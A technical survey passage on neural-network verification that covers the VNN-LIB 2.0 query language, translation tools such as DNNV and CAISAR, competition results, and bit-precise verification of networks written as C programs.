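Version 1.0 also assumes one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. Benchmark authors got around this by merging models. The competition's cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to a discriminator, a network that judges the generated images. The cersyve benchmark combines a control system's dynamics and its control policy in a single ONNX model. Roy and colleagues point out that the verified file then differs from the deployed files. If the merged model contains two copies of one network, solvers cannot share bounds between the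 copies.

### DNNP, WhyML and Vehicle

VNN-LIB is a language for exchanging properties between programs. People who write properties by hand want shorter notation, named definitions and access to their data, which several other languages offer.

DNNP, the property language of DNNV, is embedded in Python. The running example's property takes one expression:

```
Forall(x, Implies(-1 <= x <= 1, N(x) <= 2.5))
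```

A DNNP file states the original property, without negation. It can import any Python package, including the code that loaded the training data. Shriver and colleagues demonstrate this with a robustness property on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Their file downloads the images, picks one by number, and takes the radius ε from the command line. It also rescales the image by subtracting the mean pixel value (0.2860) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.3530), so that pixel values from 0 to 1 become network inputs from about −0.81 to 2.02. But because the file is a Python program, its meaning depends on the installed packages and the downloaded data, and a verifier written in another language has to run Python to get the set of inputs to examine.

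CAISAR uses Why3's language, WhyML. The running example's property is written in it as the goal "for every x with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the network's output is at most 2.5". Users can define "robust around x₀ within ε" once and apply the definition to many images and networks. The meaning of a WhyML property does not depend on a Python environment, but the network verifiers do not read WhyML, so CAISAR has to reduce every goal to a form that the target verifier accepts.

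Vehicle, a specification language by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, focuses on the gap between the properties engineers have in mind and the inputs networks receive. The ACAS Xu property in the first section limits physical quantities such as distance and speed, but the network's inputs are rescaled numbers. In Vehicle, the user states the property in physical units and writes the rescaling as a function, and a compiler generates the query about the rescaled inputs. The user therefore doesn't have to convert the limits by hand, a step no verifier could check because it receives only the converted numbers.

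Roy and colleagues list DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle as higher-level tools, and intend VNN-LIB as the common language between such tools and the solvers. The tools' own languages therefore do not compete directly with VNN-LIB.

### Declaring a network in VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new standard in December 2025. Roy, Antony, Gimelli and Daggitt published its theory in May 2026. A query in version 2.0 starts with a version line, then declares one or more networks, and ends with assertions. After the version line, the running example becomes:

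```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

Each declaration gives a name, a number type and a shape. Indices start at zero and must cover every dimension, so X[0,1] is the only way to write x₂. A network can have several inputs and outputs, each with its own shape and type.

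The declaration is an interface and does not name an ONNX file. The user gives the solver a separate mapping from f to a file, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order. The names X and Y therefore don't have to appear in the file, and engineers can re-export the model with different internal names without rewriting the query.

Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not allow conversions, not even the harmless one from 16-bit to 32-bit floating-point numbers. Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a comparison without variables, such as 0.0 ≤ 1.0, is not a valid assertion.

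### Network theories and the missing semantics of ONNX

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, while a VNN-LIB file refers to a model stored elsewhere. The meaning of a VNN-LIB query therefore depends on the meaning of an ONNX model, and ONNX has no formal semantics. ONNX also keeps changing, so a semantics for it written into VNN-LIB would have to be revised with every ONNX release.

Roy and colleagues avoid both problems with a network theory, which is a list of everything that a model format must supply before VNN-LIB queries about it have a meaning. Its main entries are:

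| The format must supply | In ONNX | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| number types and the values they contain | float64, int32 and others | real numbers |
| a representation of tensors | TensorProto objects | the input (1, 0) |
| a representation of models | .onnx files | a file with three operations |
| references to the outputs of nodes | names | "z", "a" and "y" |
| a list of the model's final outputs | the graph's output list | "y" |
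| the function that computes each node output | no formal definition | for "z", (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) |

The theory must also define comparison and arithmetic for its number types. It needs rules for deciding whether a constant, tensor or model has a given type and whether two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same graph but possibly different weights.

VNN-LIB 2.0 is defined relative to these entries, so filling in the table for a particular ONNX version gives a complete query language for that version. If a later ONNX release adds a floating-point type, only the table changes. In practice, each table corresponds to an opset, which is a numbered edition of ONNX's operator definitions. The solver reads the opset from the model file and should report an error if a query involves models with different opsets. The definition is not specific to ONNX, and a table for PyTorch's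 own file format would work equally well.

This shows where the semantics are missing and confines the gap to one row of the table, but does not fill it. Until someone defines what each ONNX operator computes, two verifiers can follow the VNN-LIB standard exactly and still return different verdicts because they interpret an operator differently. Nobody will disagree about what matrix multiplication and ReLU compute over real numbers. But in floating-point arithmetic, even a sum of three numbers can depend on the order of the additions, so a formal definition has to specify that order or allow several results.

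A working group for an ONNX safety-related profile has been trying to close this gap since 2024 by developing a semantics for a subset of ONNX. According to Roy and colleagues, it had not announced a release date as of May 2026. Without such a semantics, the competition runs every counterexample through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, which makes the results reproducible but defines the network's behaviour by one implementation.

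### What a query means

The semantics of a query follows from the network theory in two steps. Let N be the network declarations, M the mapping from their names to model files, and X a choice of values for all the declared inputs. The first step runs the models on X and records the value of every declared variable in an environment Δ(N, M, X). The second step evaluates the assertions in that environment. The query is satisfiable if

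there is an X such that every assertion is true in Δ(N, M, X).

In the running example, X = (1, 0) gives Y = 2. This choice satisfies the four input assertions but not the assertion Y > 2.5, so it fails. Every other choice in the square fails too, because y never exceeds 2 there. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property holds. This definition settles whether a query describes a safe zone or a counterexample, since a query always describes what the solver should look for.

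The example uses the type "real", which ONNX does not have. Deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, but many solvers treat the arithmetic as exact, and the standard would have had few users if it excluded those solvers. The standard therefore allows real-valued queries, in which every variable must have the type real. Whoever writes such a query allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the deployed network. Formally, Roy and colleagues construct a second network theory from the first. It keeps the model files and the names of node outputs, replaces all the number types with the real numbers, and interprets each model as a function on real numbers. The rest of the standard applies without change.

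A user who writes float32 in the file is asking for a verdict about 32-bit arithmetic. A solver that assumes exact arithmetic solves a different problem, and the declared type makes the mismatch visible. Version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they wanted.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical definitions and proofs. This forces the syntax, types and semantics to fit together, and gives readers a reference when the prose is unclear. Such a reference helps with the paper's typing rule for isomorphic networks, for example, which ends with the keyword for equal networks. The Agda version could also be a basis for proving that a solver or translator handles queries correctly. It does not verify any existing solver, and the C++ parser that solvers are likely to use is a separate program.

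### Hidden tensors and copies of a network

Version 2.0 can refer to the inside of a network, which version 1.0 could not. If the ONNX file of the running example names its inner tensors "z" and "a", two more lines between the input and the output make them available:

```
(declare-hidden Z real [1,2] "z")
(declare-hidden A real [1,2] "a")
```

Z[0,0] is now the pre-activation z₁ and A[0,0] is the post-activation a₁. Using these names in both tools prevents the confusion between z₁ and a₁ described in the first section. Roy and colleagues intended them for other uses, such as constraining the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other. An assertion about Z is part of the verification query, and nothing marks it as a bound that a tool has proved.

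Access to hidden tensors also makes a query less independent of the ONNX file. Input and output declarations still work after engineers export the model again, but "z" must match a name in the file. If the export program renames the tensor, the query becomes invalid. If it merges the multiplication and the ReLU into one operation, z no longer exists as a separate tensor. Any fact about an inner neuron therefore applies to one particular file, even if another file computes the same function.

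Other new declarations concern several networks at once. Monotonicity needs two copies of the same network. To check that y never falls when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same, the author declares a second network and marks it as equal to f:

```
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
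```

With both inputs limited to the square, this query is unsatisfiable, because neither a₁ nor a₂ ever decreases when x₁ grows. Version 1.0 would have required merging both copies into a single model with four ReLU neurons, and the solver would have computed bounds for all four. With equal-to, a solver that has proved −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 for f can use the same bound for g, since the weights and the input region are the same. If g had a larger input region, the bound might not hold there. The keyword guarantees only that the networks are identical, so the solver must still compare the regions.

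Equality here means that both names refer to the same model file. Two different files that compute the same function do not count as equal, so the solver can rely on the declaration without proving anything about the networks. A network marked as equal or isomorphic must refer to a network without either mark, which rules out circular references.

The keyword isomorphic-to covers networks with the same graph and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Bounds do not carry over directly between them. For example, if retraining changes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ to z₁′ = 1.1x₁ + x₂, the old bound of 2 fails because z₁′ reaches 2.1 at (1, 1). But the solver can match corresponding neurons and bound their difference. If both networks receive the same input, z₁′ − z₁ equals 0.1x₁ and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Separate intervals for the two neurons would allow a difference of up to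 4.1.

Roy and colleagues expect that sharing such deductions will make solvers drastically more efficient. This is plausible, since the solver avoids repeated work, but they report no experiment that measures the gain.

### Adoption

The designers tried to make the change easy for solver developers. Daggitt's announcement offered parsers for C++, Python and Julia, which he says are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers, and he planned for students to help with upgrades. The standard also defines subsets of the language and a common command line through which a solver reports which features it supports. Developers can therefore start with single-network queries and add support for other features later.

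The 2026 competition was the first large test. Ladner and colleagues describe adoption as wide and report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 benchmarks. But all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered an unsupported construct. SobolBox took part even though it accepted only version 1.0. Agate read version 2.0, but its parser did not support strict inequalities, so it would have rejected the last line of the running example's query.

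A solver can also read the new format without using its new features. The official Python package for VNN-LIB can convert a query into the form that earlier competitions used. For an ordinary robustness property, this conversion is enough to let the verifier behind the parser stay unchanged.

The extended track gives better evidence. Four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, with 50 instances each. A tool could earn at most 100 points per benchmark, and so at most 200 without scoring on any of these four. Four tools scored higher: α,β-CROWN with 600 points, Vibecheck with 574, PyRAT with 478 and NNV with 271.3. PyRAT's developers report that they added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties, using abstract domains that track relations between the networks. Seven of the thirteen entrants do not appear in the extended ranking.

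The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027, together with its standard command line. Judging by their names, the four new benchmarks concern non-linear arithmetic, isomorphic networks, monotonicity and networks with several kinds of input. None seems to involve a property of hidden tensors, so the competition may not yet have tested the feature that verifiers would need most to exchange facts about inner neurons.

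## Translating one problem for many verifiers

A problem written once in ONNX and a property language must be translated for verifiers that accept only part of what those formats allow. DNNV and CAISAR do this in five steps. They parse the files into an operation graph, simplify the graph, reduce the property to a form the target verifier accepts, write the graph and property in the verifier's input format, and read back the result. Every step must preserve the answer to the original problem.

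### Simplifying the network

DNNV applies seven simplifications to the graph. One removes batch normalisation, an operation that many verifiers do not support. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's value to make training easier. After training it uses four fixed numbers for each neuron: a mean μ, a standard deviation σ, a scale γ and a shift β. If the preceding affine layer computes u = Wx + b, the normalised value is

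z = γ(u − μ)/σ + β.

Both operations are affine, so one affine layer can do the work of two. Substituting Wx + b for u gives

z = W′x + b′, where W′ = γW/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

Suppose training had produced the first neuron of the running example as u₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, followed by batch normalisation with μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. Merging the two gives a weight of 2/2 = 1 for each input and a constant of (3 − 3)/2 = 0, so the neuron becomes z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the one used so far. If no suitable layer comes before the batch normalisation, DNNV converts it into a separate convolution.

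DNNV's other simplifications are similar. It joins a matrix multiplication to the addition that follows it, merges two consecutive affine layers into one, and does the same for some pairs of convolutions. It deletes operations that leave the data unchanged, attaches padding to the next convolution or pooling operation, and moves activation functions ahead of reshaping operations so that later steps have fewer patterns to recognise. This regularity matters for a verifier like Neurify, which accepts only convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all with ReLU activations.

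Shriver and colleagues require the simplified network to compute the same output as the original for every input. The algebra above guarantees this in exact arithmetic, but a computer has to round the folded weights again, so the two networks' outputs can differ in their last digits.

Without that requirement, a translator could go much further. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed layers from a network and retrained the smaller version to imitate the original. Their example was DAVE-2, a steering network with 82,669 neurons. Neurify ran on it for an average of 20,000 seconds and still returned "unknown". On a retrained version with 74,045 neurons, Neurify took about 5,000 seconds per property, and the steering angles differed from the original's by a mean squared error of 0.008. But a proof about the retrained network does not apply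 to the original, so the developers would have to deploy the new one.

### Reducing the property

Some verifiers handle only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, handles only local robustness. For such verifiers, DNNV appends two layers to the network that classify each output as a violation or not. This turns a general property into a question about which class scores highest.

The procedure starts by negating the property and rewriting the negation as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of linear inequalities that must all be true together, and it becomes a verification problem of its own. DNNV writes the inequalities on the output y as Ay ≤ c and appends these layers:

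h = ReLU(Ay − c), s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + …, s₁ = 0.

Each hᵢ is zero exactly when y satisfies inequality i. Their sum s₀ is therefore zero when y satisfies every inequality, which makes y a violation, and is positive otherwise. The new property is that s₀ > s₁ for every permitted input.

In the running example, the negated property is y > 2.5, or −y < −2.5. DNNV needs "≤" instead of "<", so it replaces −2.5 with the next smaller number the computer can represent, −2.5 − δ. For 32-bit numbers, δ is about 0.00000024. The added neuron is h = ReLU(2.5 + δ − y). Since y never exceeds 2, h is always at least 0.5, so s₀ always wins and the property holds.

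Real numbers have no "next smaller" value, so the proof depends on finite precision, as Shriver and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss a violation with y between 2.5 and 2.5 + δ. The reduction also gives the verifier three open neurons to handle instead of two, because the interval bound 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 puts the input to the new ReLU between about −1.5 and 2.5, which leaves its phase open.

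More complicated properties need more neurons or more problems. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" when it classifies an image as a coat. The property is violated if "coat" scores higher than the nine other classes and "sneaker" scores higher than "pullover". These ten inequalities must hold together, so they form one problem, and the first added layer has ten neurons. A ten-class robustness property can be violated in nine ways, so it becomes nine problems with one inequality each, and the verifier has to prove all nine.

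### Printing the input and reading the answer

Supporting another verifier takes relatively little code once the shared steps exist. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines connect it to its 13 verifiers. Planet needed the most, 437 lines, while BaB and BaBSB needed 89 because they reuse Planet's input translator.

After a verifier runs, DNNV converts its output to "sat" (it found a violation), "unsat" (the property holds), "unknown" or "error". If the verifier returns a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm that it violates the property. This test can expose a translation error that causes a false "sat", but not one that causes a false "unsat", because an "unsat" result includes no input to test.

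If the translator splits a property, it must also recombine the verdicts. The CAISAR manual describes this for Marabou, a verifier that does not accept disjunctions. CAISAR splits a goal that contains a disjunction into parts, calls Marabou on each one, and computes the answer to the original goal from the results.

### What the rise from 30 to 74 per cent counts

Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV increased verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 per cent. They paired each of 13 verifiers with each of the 19 benchmarks that the verifiers' developers had used, giving 247 pairs. They excluded 24 pairs because the benchmark contained activation functions that the verifier could not handle. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. Planet's support rose from 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum's from 1 to 13. If the excluded pairs are counted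 as unsupported, the overall rates are 28 and 67 per cent.

A pair counts as supported if the verifier can run on the benchmark, even if it solves none of the problems. Each benchmark counts equally, although one has a single property and two have 10,000 each. The figure therefore measures how far translation overcame format incompatibilities, not how many more properties the verifiers could prove.

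Translation through ONNX can also exclude a benchmark. Planet, BaB and Marabou could read the Collision Detection benchmark in their own formats, but DNNV could not support it because ONNX could not express the benchmark's max-pooling operation on a flat tensor. DNNV did make the DAVE benchmark, previously in a format only Neurify could read, available to other verifiers. Reluplex still could not run it because Reluplex does not support convolutions, and MIPVerify could not accept the shape of the input regions.

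### Moving the specification into the network

CAISAR starts from a richer language, so it has to do more before a verifier can read the problem. Its WhyML specifications use built-in functions that load a model, apply it to a vector or select an entry. In an interpretation phase, CAISAR evaluates whatever it can. For the running example, it loads the ONNX file and replaces "for every vector x of length 2" with "for every x₁ and x₂". If the specification covers a dataset, CAISAR reads the samples and fills in their values.

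This works only if CAISAR can determine the length of every vector. According to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), it has prompted users for missing lengths since version 2.0. CAISAR also cannot directly handle properties that alternate "for every" with "there is", because the files it prints must not contain quantifiers.

What remains after interpretation may still be too complicated for the verifier. Alberti and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and the condition

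nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

The condition does arithmetic on an input, uses two networks, and feeds the output of one into the other. VNN-LIB 1.0 supports none of these. CAISAR therefore builds a single network, nn₃, that takes x₀, x₁ and ε as its inputs and computes the whole left-hand side:

1. Three Gather nodes each select one entry of the input tensor.
2. A copy of nn₁ receives x₁, and an Add node computes x₁ + ε.
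3. A Concat node joins these two values into one tensor, which goes into a copy of nn₂.
4. A second copy of nn₁ receives x₀, and a final Add node produces the sum.

Suppose nn₁ is a single ReLU and nn₂ is the running example. For x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first copy of nn₁ returns 0.5 and the Add node returns 0.6. The running example maps (0.5, 0.6) to ReLU(1.1) + ReLU(−0.1) = 1.1. The second copy of nn₁ adds 1, so nn₃ returns 2.1.

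The verifier now has the ordinary problem of checking whether nn₃ stays above zero for all permitted inputs. nn₃ returns 0 when all three inputs are 0, so if the input limits allow that point, the verifier can report it as a counterexample. The three numbers are directly the values of x₀, x₁ and ε. Merging the networks causes duplication, as it did in the merged models that benchmark authors built for VNN-LIB 1.0. The two original networks have three ReLU neurons in total, and nn₃ has four.

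CAISAR compares two networks similarly, by running them side by side on a shared input. In principle, it could embed any expression that ONNX can represent. Alberti and colleagues restrict the method to simple linear arithmetic because many verifiers don't support some ONNX operators. Few support the conditional operator, for example. An excerpt of CAISAR's code hosted by Frama-C shows that the program reports an error if it encounters a conditional or a quantifier at this stage. Alberti and colleagues consider it an open question how much of a specification should go into the network, because a more convenient specification can produce a harder verification problem.

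### Support vector machines as graphs

The same graph can represent models that are not neural networks, such as support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples called support vectors. To decide between two classes, it multiplies the input by each support vector, applies a kernel function to the results, sums them using learned weights, and adds a constant. The sign of the total determines the class.

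An SVM with more than two classes often makes one such comparison for every pair of classes, and a class's score is the number of comparisons it wins. Ten digits require 45 comparisons, and each digit gets a score from 0 to 9, with ties possible.

CAISAR translates the SVM into three groups of nodes. The first computes the kernel values, the second decides the contests, and the third adds up the wins. Any verifier that supports the operations in these nodes can then analyse the SVM, though deciding a contest involves a jump from 0 to 1, which the triangle relaxation for ReLUs does not cover.

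Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten images of handwritten digits, comparing PyRAT with SAVer, a verifier built specifically for SVMs. The two agreed on every image, finding the classification robust for eight and not robust for two. On the first image, SAVer took 35 milliseconds and PyRAT, called through CAISAR, took 19.1 seconds. Across the ten images, PyRAT took 350 to 546 times as long as SAVer. PyRAT's times stayed between 18.6 and 22.0 seconds whether or not the classification was robust, so much of that time may be fixed overhead. However, SAVer can check only robustness, and its development appears to have stopped.

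### The stated property and the verified one

To get from physical units to the values that an ACAS Xu network uses, the conversion subtracts a mean from each quantity and divides by a range. With the constants in CAISAR's source code, which Frama-C hosts, three of the limits in property 1 change as follows:

| Quantity | Stated limit | Conversion | Limit on the network's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
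| Distance to the intruder | at least 55,947.691 | (55,947.691 − 19,791) / 60,261 | at least 0.6000015 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 | (60 − 600) / 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | (1,500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 | at most 3.99113 |

The embedding gap is the difference between the property that people state and the one that the verifier checks. Small errors here go unnoticed. If somebody rounds 3.99113 to 4, a proof shows only that the score is at most 1,503.3. If somebody leaves out the score conversion and checks whether the network's raw output is at most 1,500, that bound corresponds to a physical score of about 561,000. The verifier would very probably return "holds", which would be correct for the property it was given.

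Physical units make such errors easier to find. Frama-C's *acas xu*, a chapter of the CAISAR manual, describes property 3 as covering an intruder directly ahead at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800. An engineer can compare those numbers with a requirements document, which is much harder with the normalized values −0.3035 and −0.2986.

CAISAR lets the user write the conversion as WhyML functions and then moves it into the network. The resulting ONNX file accepts physical values, normalises them, runs the original network and converts the score back. Vehicle instead converts the limits in the query and leaves the network unchanged. With both tools, the user has to supply the right constants.

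### What happened when verifiers received the edited networks

Alberti and colleagues ran four verifiers on ten ACAS Xu properties, once with normalised limits and once with physical units and the conversion inside the network. PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in the normalised form. The table gives the time for each of these six proofs and what happened to the same properties in the other runs:

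| Property | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, physical units | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, physical units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 s | 11 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 19 s | 38 s | 4 s | crash |
| 4 | 25 s | timeout | 4 s | 4 s |
| 6 | 156 s | timeout | 7 s | crash |
| 9 | 61 s | timeout | 6 s | 9 s |
| 10 | 13 s | timeout | 4 s | 5 s |

With physical units, PyRAT proved only two. The conversion takes only a handful of additions and multiplications, so the slowdown is surprisingly large. Alberti and colleagues attribute overhead of this kind to flattening: CAISAR handles each input as a separate one-element tensor, whereas verifiers work best on large tensors. But nnenum hardly slowed down where it ran, so the slowdown depends heavily on the verifier. Users who see only the timeout could easily conclude that the property is hard to prove.

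Failures caused by an unsupported operator are easier to diagnose. Marabou failed on all ten edited networks within five seconds because it does not support the Concat operator, which CAISAR's method always needs. A known bug in nnenum's ONNX parser caused its crashes.

The results from maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, are more worrying. On the edited networks it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which should have none. It also reported a counterexample to property 10, even in the normalised form, which Marabou itself had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding, since CAISAR prints its specifications in double precision while the networks use single precision. They also found that Marabou and maraboupy behave inconsistently and reported this to the developers. Marabou's public issue list already contained a February 2024 report that its C++ and Python parsers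 handled a network with max pooling differently. Translators have such bugs too, and version 5.0 of CAISAR, released in December 2025, corrected one in its conversion from the NNET format to ONNX.

Two further tests involved pairs of networks. In the first, one network fed its output into another. Maraboupy returned "invalid" within an hour, most likely because it found a counterexample, while nnenum and PyRAT timed out. In the second, the two networks' outputs had to stay within a small distance of each other, and every verifier timed out. CAISAR can therefore state such properties and pass them to existing verifiers, but there is little evidence so far that the verifiers can prove or disprove them.

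### When merging removes a neuron

Merging layers creates a problem that these tests would miss, because it does not affect the verdict. In the batch-normalised version of the running example, u₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 lies between −1 and 7 on the input square. A verifier that reads the original file can report this bound, but folding removes u₁, so a second verifier that receives the simplified graph has only z₁.

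A translator needs the constants to convert the bound. With them, it can compute (−1 − 3)/2 = −2 and (7 − 3)/2 = 2, so z₁ lies between −2 and 2. If it keeps only the new graph and matches neurons by position, it will apply u₁'s lower bound of −1 to z₁ and wrongly exclude every input with x₁ + x₂ < −1.

Two merged affine layers are harder to handle because the values between them disappear. A bound on one of those values becomes an inequality over several neurons in the preceding layer, which a verifier that stores only intervals can't use. DNNV and CAISAR also add neurons that have no counterpart in the user's network, so a verifier that reads the original file can't use bounds on them.

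## Bringing in model checkers

Model checkers analyse programs or systems that move from state to state, and they do not read ONNX or VNN-LIB. Developers can bring a network to them in two ways. The first is to write the network out as C code and give it to a software model checker, which makes rounding part of the problem but hides the network's layers. The second is to keep the network as it is, describe the system around it, and use a network verifier to answer the queries that model checking produces. This keeps the layers but requires several copies of them.

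### The network as a C program

In C, the running example and its property look like this:

```
float relu(float z) { return z > 0.0f ? z : 0.0f; }

int main() {
  float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= -1.0f && x1 <= 1.0f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= -1.0f && x2 <= 1.0f);
  float y = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 - x2);
  if (y > 2.5f) reach_error();
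  return 0;
}
```

The "nondet" calls return arbitrary numbers, and the "assume" calls discard every execution whose inputs lie outside the square. The property holds if no remaining execution calls reach_error. SV-COMP, the software-verification competition, uses this format, so any tool that competes there can read the file.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 such programs. They range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program is a self-contained C file, with 450 known to be safe and 462 known to contain a violation. SV-COMP has included the benchmark since its 2026 edition.

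C code specifies details that ONNX leaves open, such as the order of additions, and these details can change the answer. The activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it maps 15 to 0.9375 and the slightly larger number 15.00000286 to 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes real numbers would prove that the function never decreases, even though it does in the program.

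Two groups of tasks come from the network-verification competition. onnx2c translated each ONNX file into C, and the VNN-LIB property became a main function like the one above. To check the translation, Manino and colleagues ran the known counterexamples on the C code. They dropped two of the 208 tasks with known violations because none of the counterexamples for those two still violated the property. The safe tasks have no counterexamples to run, so for those they had to trust verdicts from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

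### Results from eight software verifiers

Manino and colleagues ran eight tools with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "violated" | Wrongly "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
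| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a tool answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent wrongly, and gave no definite answer for the rest. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they state that they did not change it for this study.

Many of CBMC's false alarms involve functions from C's mathematical library, such as tanh. CBMC often treats the result of such a call as an arbitrary number and then finds a violation that the real function could never cause. When Manino and colleagues added source code for these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and its correct answers from 371 to 354. But the same change raised PeSCo's false "holds" verdicts from 10 to 27. A translator to C therefore has to choose an implementation of each mathematical function, and the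 best choice depends on the verifier.

Other errors are unrelated to the library. PeSCo's ten false "holds" verdicts and 24 of CBMC's false alarms occurred on plain ReLU networks that encode logical formulas. Unsupported code is also a problem, as unsupported ONNX operators are for network verifiers. For example, CPAchecker rejected programs that call memset, a standard C function for filling memory, because its competition settings disable support for that function.

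The tools solved far fewer tasks on larger networks. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the tasks about single layers but only 3 per cent of those about reinforcement-learning networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning tasks, and no other tool solved any. No tool solved any of the 35 tasks about networks that estimate probability densities. The reinforcement-learning and density-estimation tasks came from the network-verification competition. Their networks have 64 to 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues consider the upper limit of what software verifiers can handle.

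They did not run dedicated network verifiers on the same tasks. They cite an earlier comparison in which software verifiers timed out more often, and note that network verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons. The gap in scale is large, but the two kinds of tool solve different problems, and reasoning about exact bits may be fundamentally harder than reasoning about real numbers.

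Newer versions also don't always do better. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave ten wrong answers, while its 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

### What the C code hides

C code loses the layer structure that an ONNX graph keeps. A network verifier can use that structure to bound a whole layer with a few matrix operations, but a general-purpose analyser working on C code has no direct way to do this. This may help explain why Frama-C's value analysis scaled poorly on networks. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also found it difficult to convert networks into C programs that the analysis could handle.

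The conversion can also remove the neurons' names. In the program above, z₁ exists only as the expression x1 + x2 inside a function call, so there is no variable for a bound on z₁ to refer to. A translator could store the value in a variable z1 and pass on a bound with the line `__VERIFIER_assume(z1 <= 2.0f)`. But if the bound is wrong, this line excludes real executions without warning, as a wrong invariant does in MoXI. Writing `if (z1 > 2.0f) reach_error();` instead makes the software verifier check the bound, which takes extra work. Bounds proved in exact arithmetic also need a margin for rounding.

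Another option is to convert the network into a simpler program before verifying it. A ReLU network computes a linear formula for each combination of phases, so it can be written as a decision tree. The running example becomes:

```
if (x1 + x2 >= 0)
  y = (x1 - x2 >= 0) ? 2*x1 : x1 + x2;
else
  y = (x1 - x2 >= 0) ? x1 - x2 : 0;
```

This program contains no layers, and its four branches correspond to the four rows of the phase table in the first section. However, a network with s ReLU neurons can need up to 2ˢ branches, so the conversion only moves the case analysis into the translator. The tree may also round differently from the original network, since 2*x1 replaces a sum of two rounded numbers, so a bit-precise proof about the tree would not automatically apply to the deployed network.

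### The network inside a loop

If s is the state of a controlled system and f is the network that controls it, each step has the form

s′ = g(s, f(s)),

where g describes how the surroundings respond to the network's output. A shared representation has to contain g and the set of initial states as well as the network. If the surroundings are unpredictable, g becomes a relation that allows several next states.

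Suppose the running example controls a system whose state consists of the latest reading x₁ and the previous reading x₂. The network's output y determines the next reading, and the old one moves along:

x₁′ = y/4, x₂′ = x₁.

Both readings start between 0 and 0.25, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5.

A bounded model-checking query about the first k states contains k copies of the network and uses g to connect each copy to the next. For k = 2, the first copy gives y ≤ 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second copy receives a latest reading of at most 0.125 and a previous reading of at most 0.25, so its output is at most 0.375. These bounds rule out a violation in the first two states but not in later ones.

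The k-induction method covers the later states. It adds a query, without the initial condition, to check whether k consecutive states that satisfy the property can lead to one that violates it. If they can't, and bounded model checking finds no violation in the first k states, the property always holds.

In the example, k = 1 is not enough. The state (−1, 0) gives y = 0, which is allowed, but it leads to (0, −1), where y = 1. The real system can never reach (−1, 0) because y/4 is never negative, but the query does not include this fact. With k = 2, the proof succeeds. After two steps, each reading is a quarter of an earlier output that was at most 0.5, so it lies between 0 and 0.125, and the next output is at most 0.25. This query needs three copies of the network, with six ReLU neurons instead of two.

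An invariant can make the proof smaller. If the query also states that both readings are non-negative, which is true at the start and after every step, k = 1 is enough. Because y is then at least 2x₁, the property gives x₁ ≤ 0.25, and the next output is at most 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. The invariant removes one copy of the network from the query, so invariants are among the most useful facts another technique could supply.

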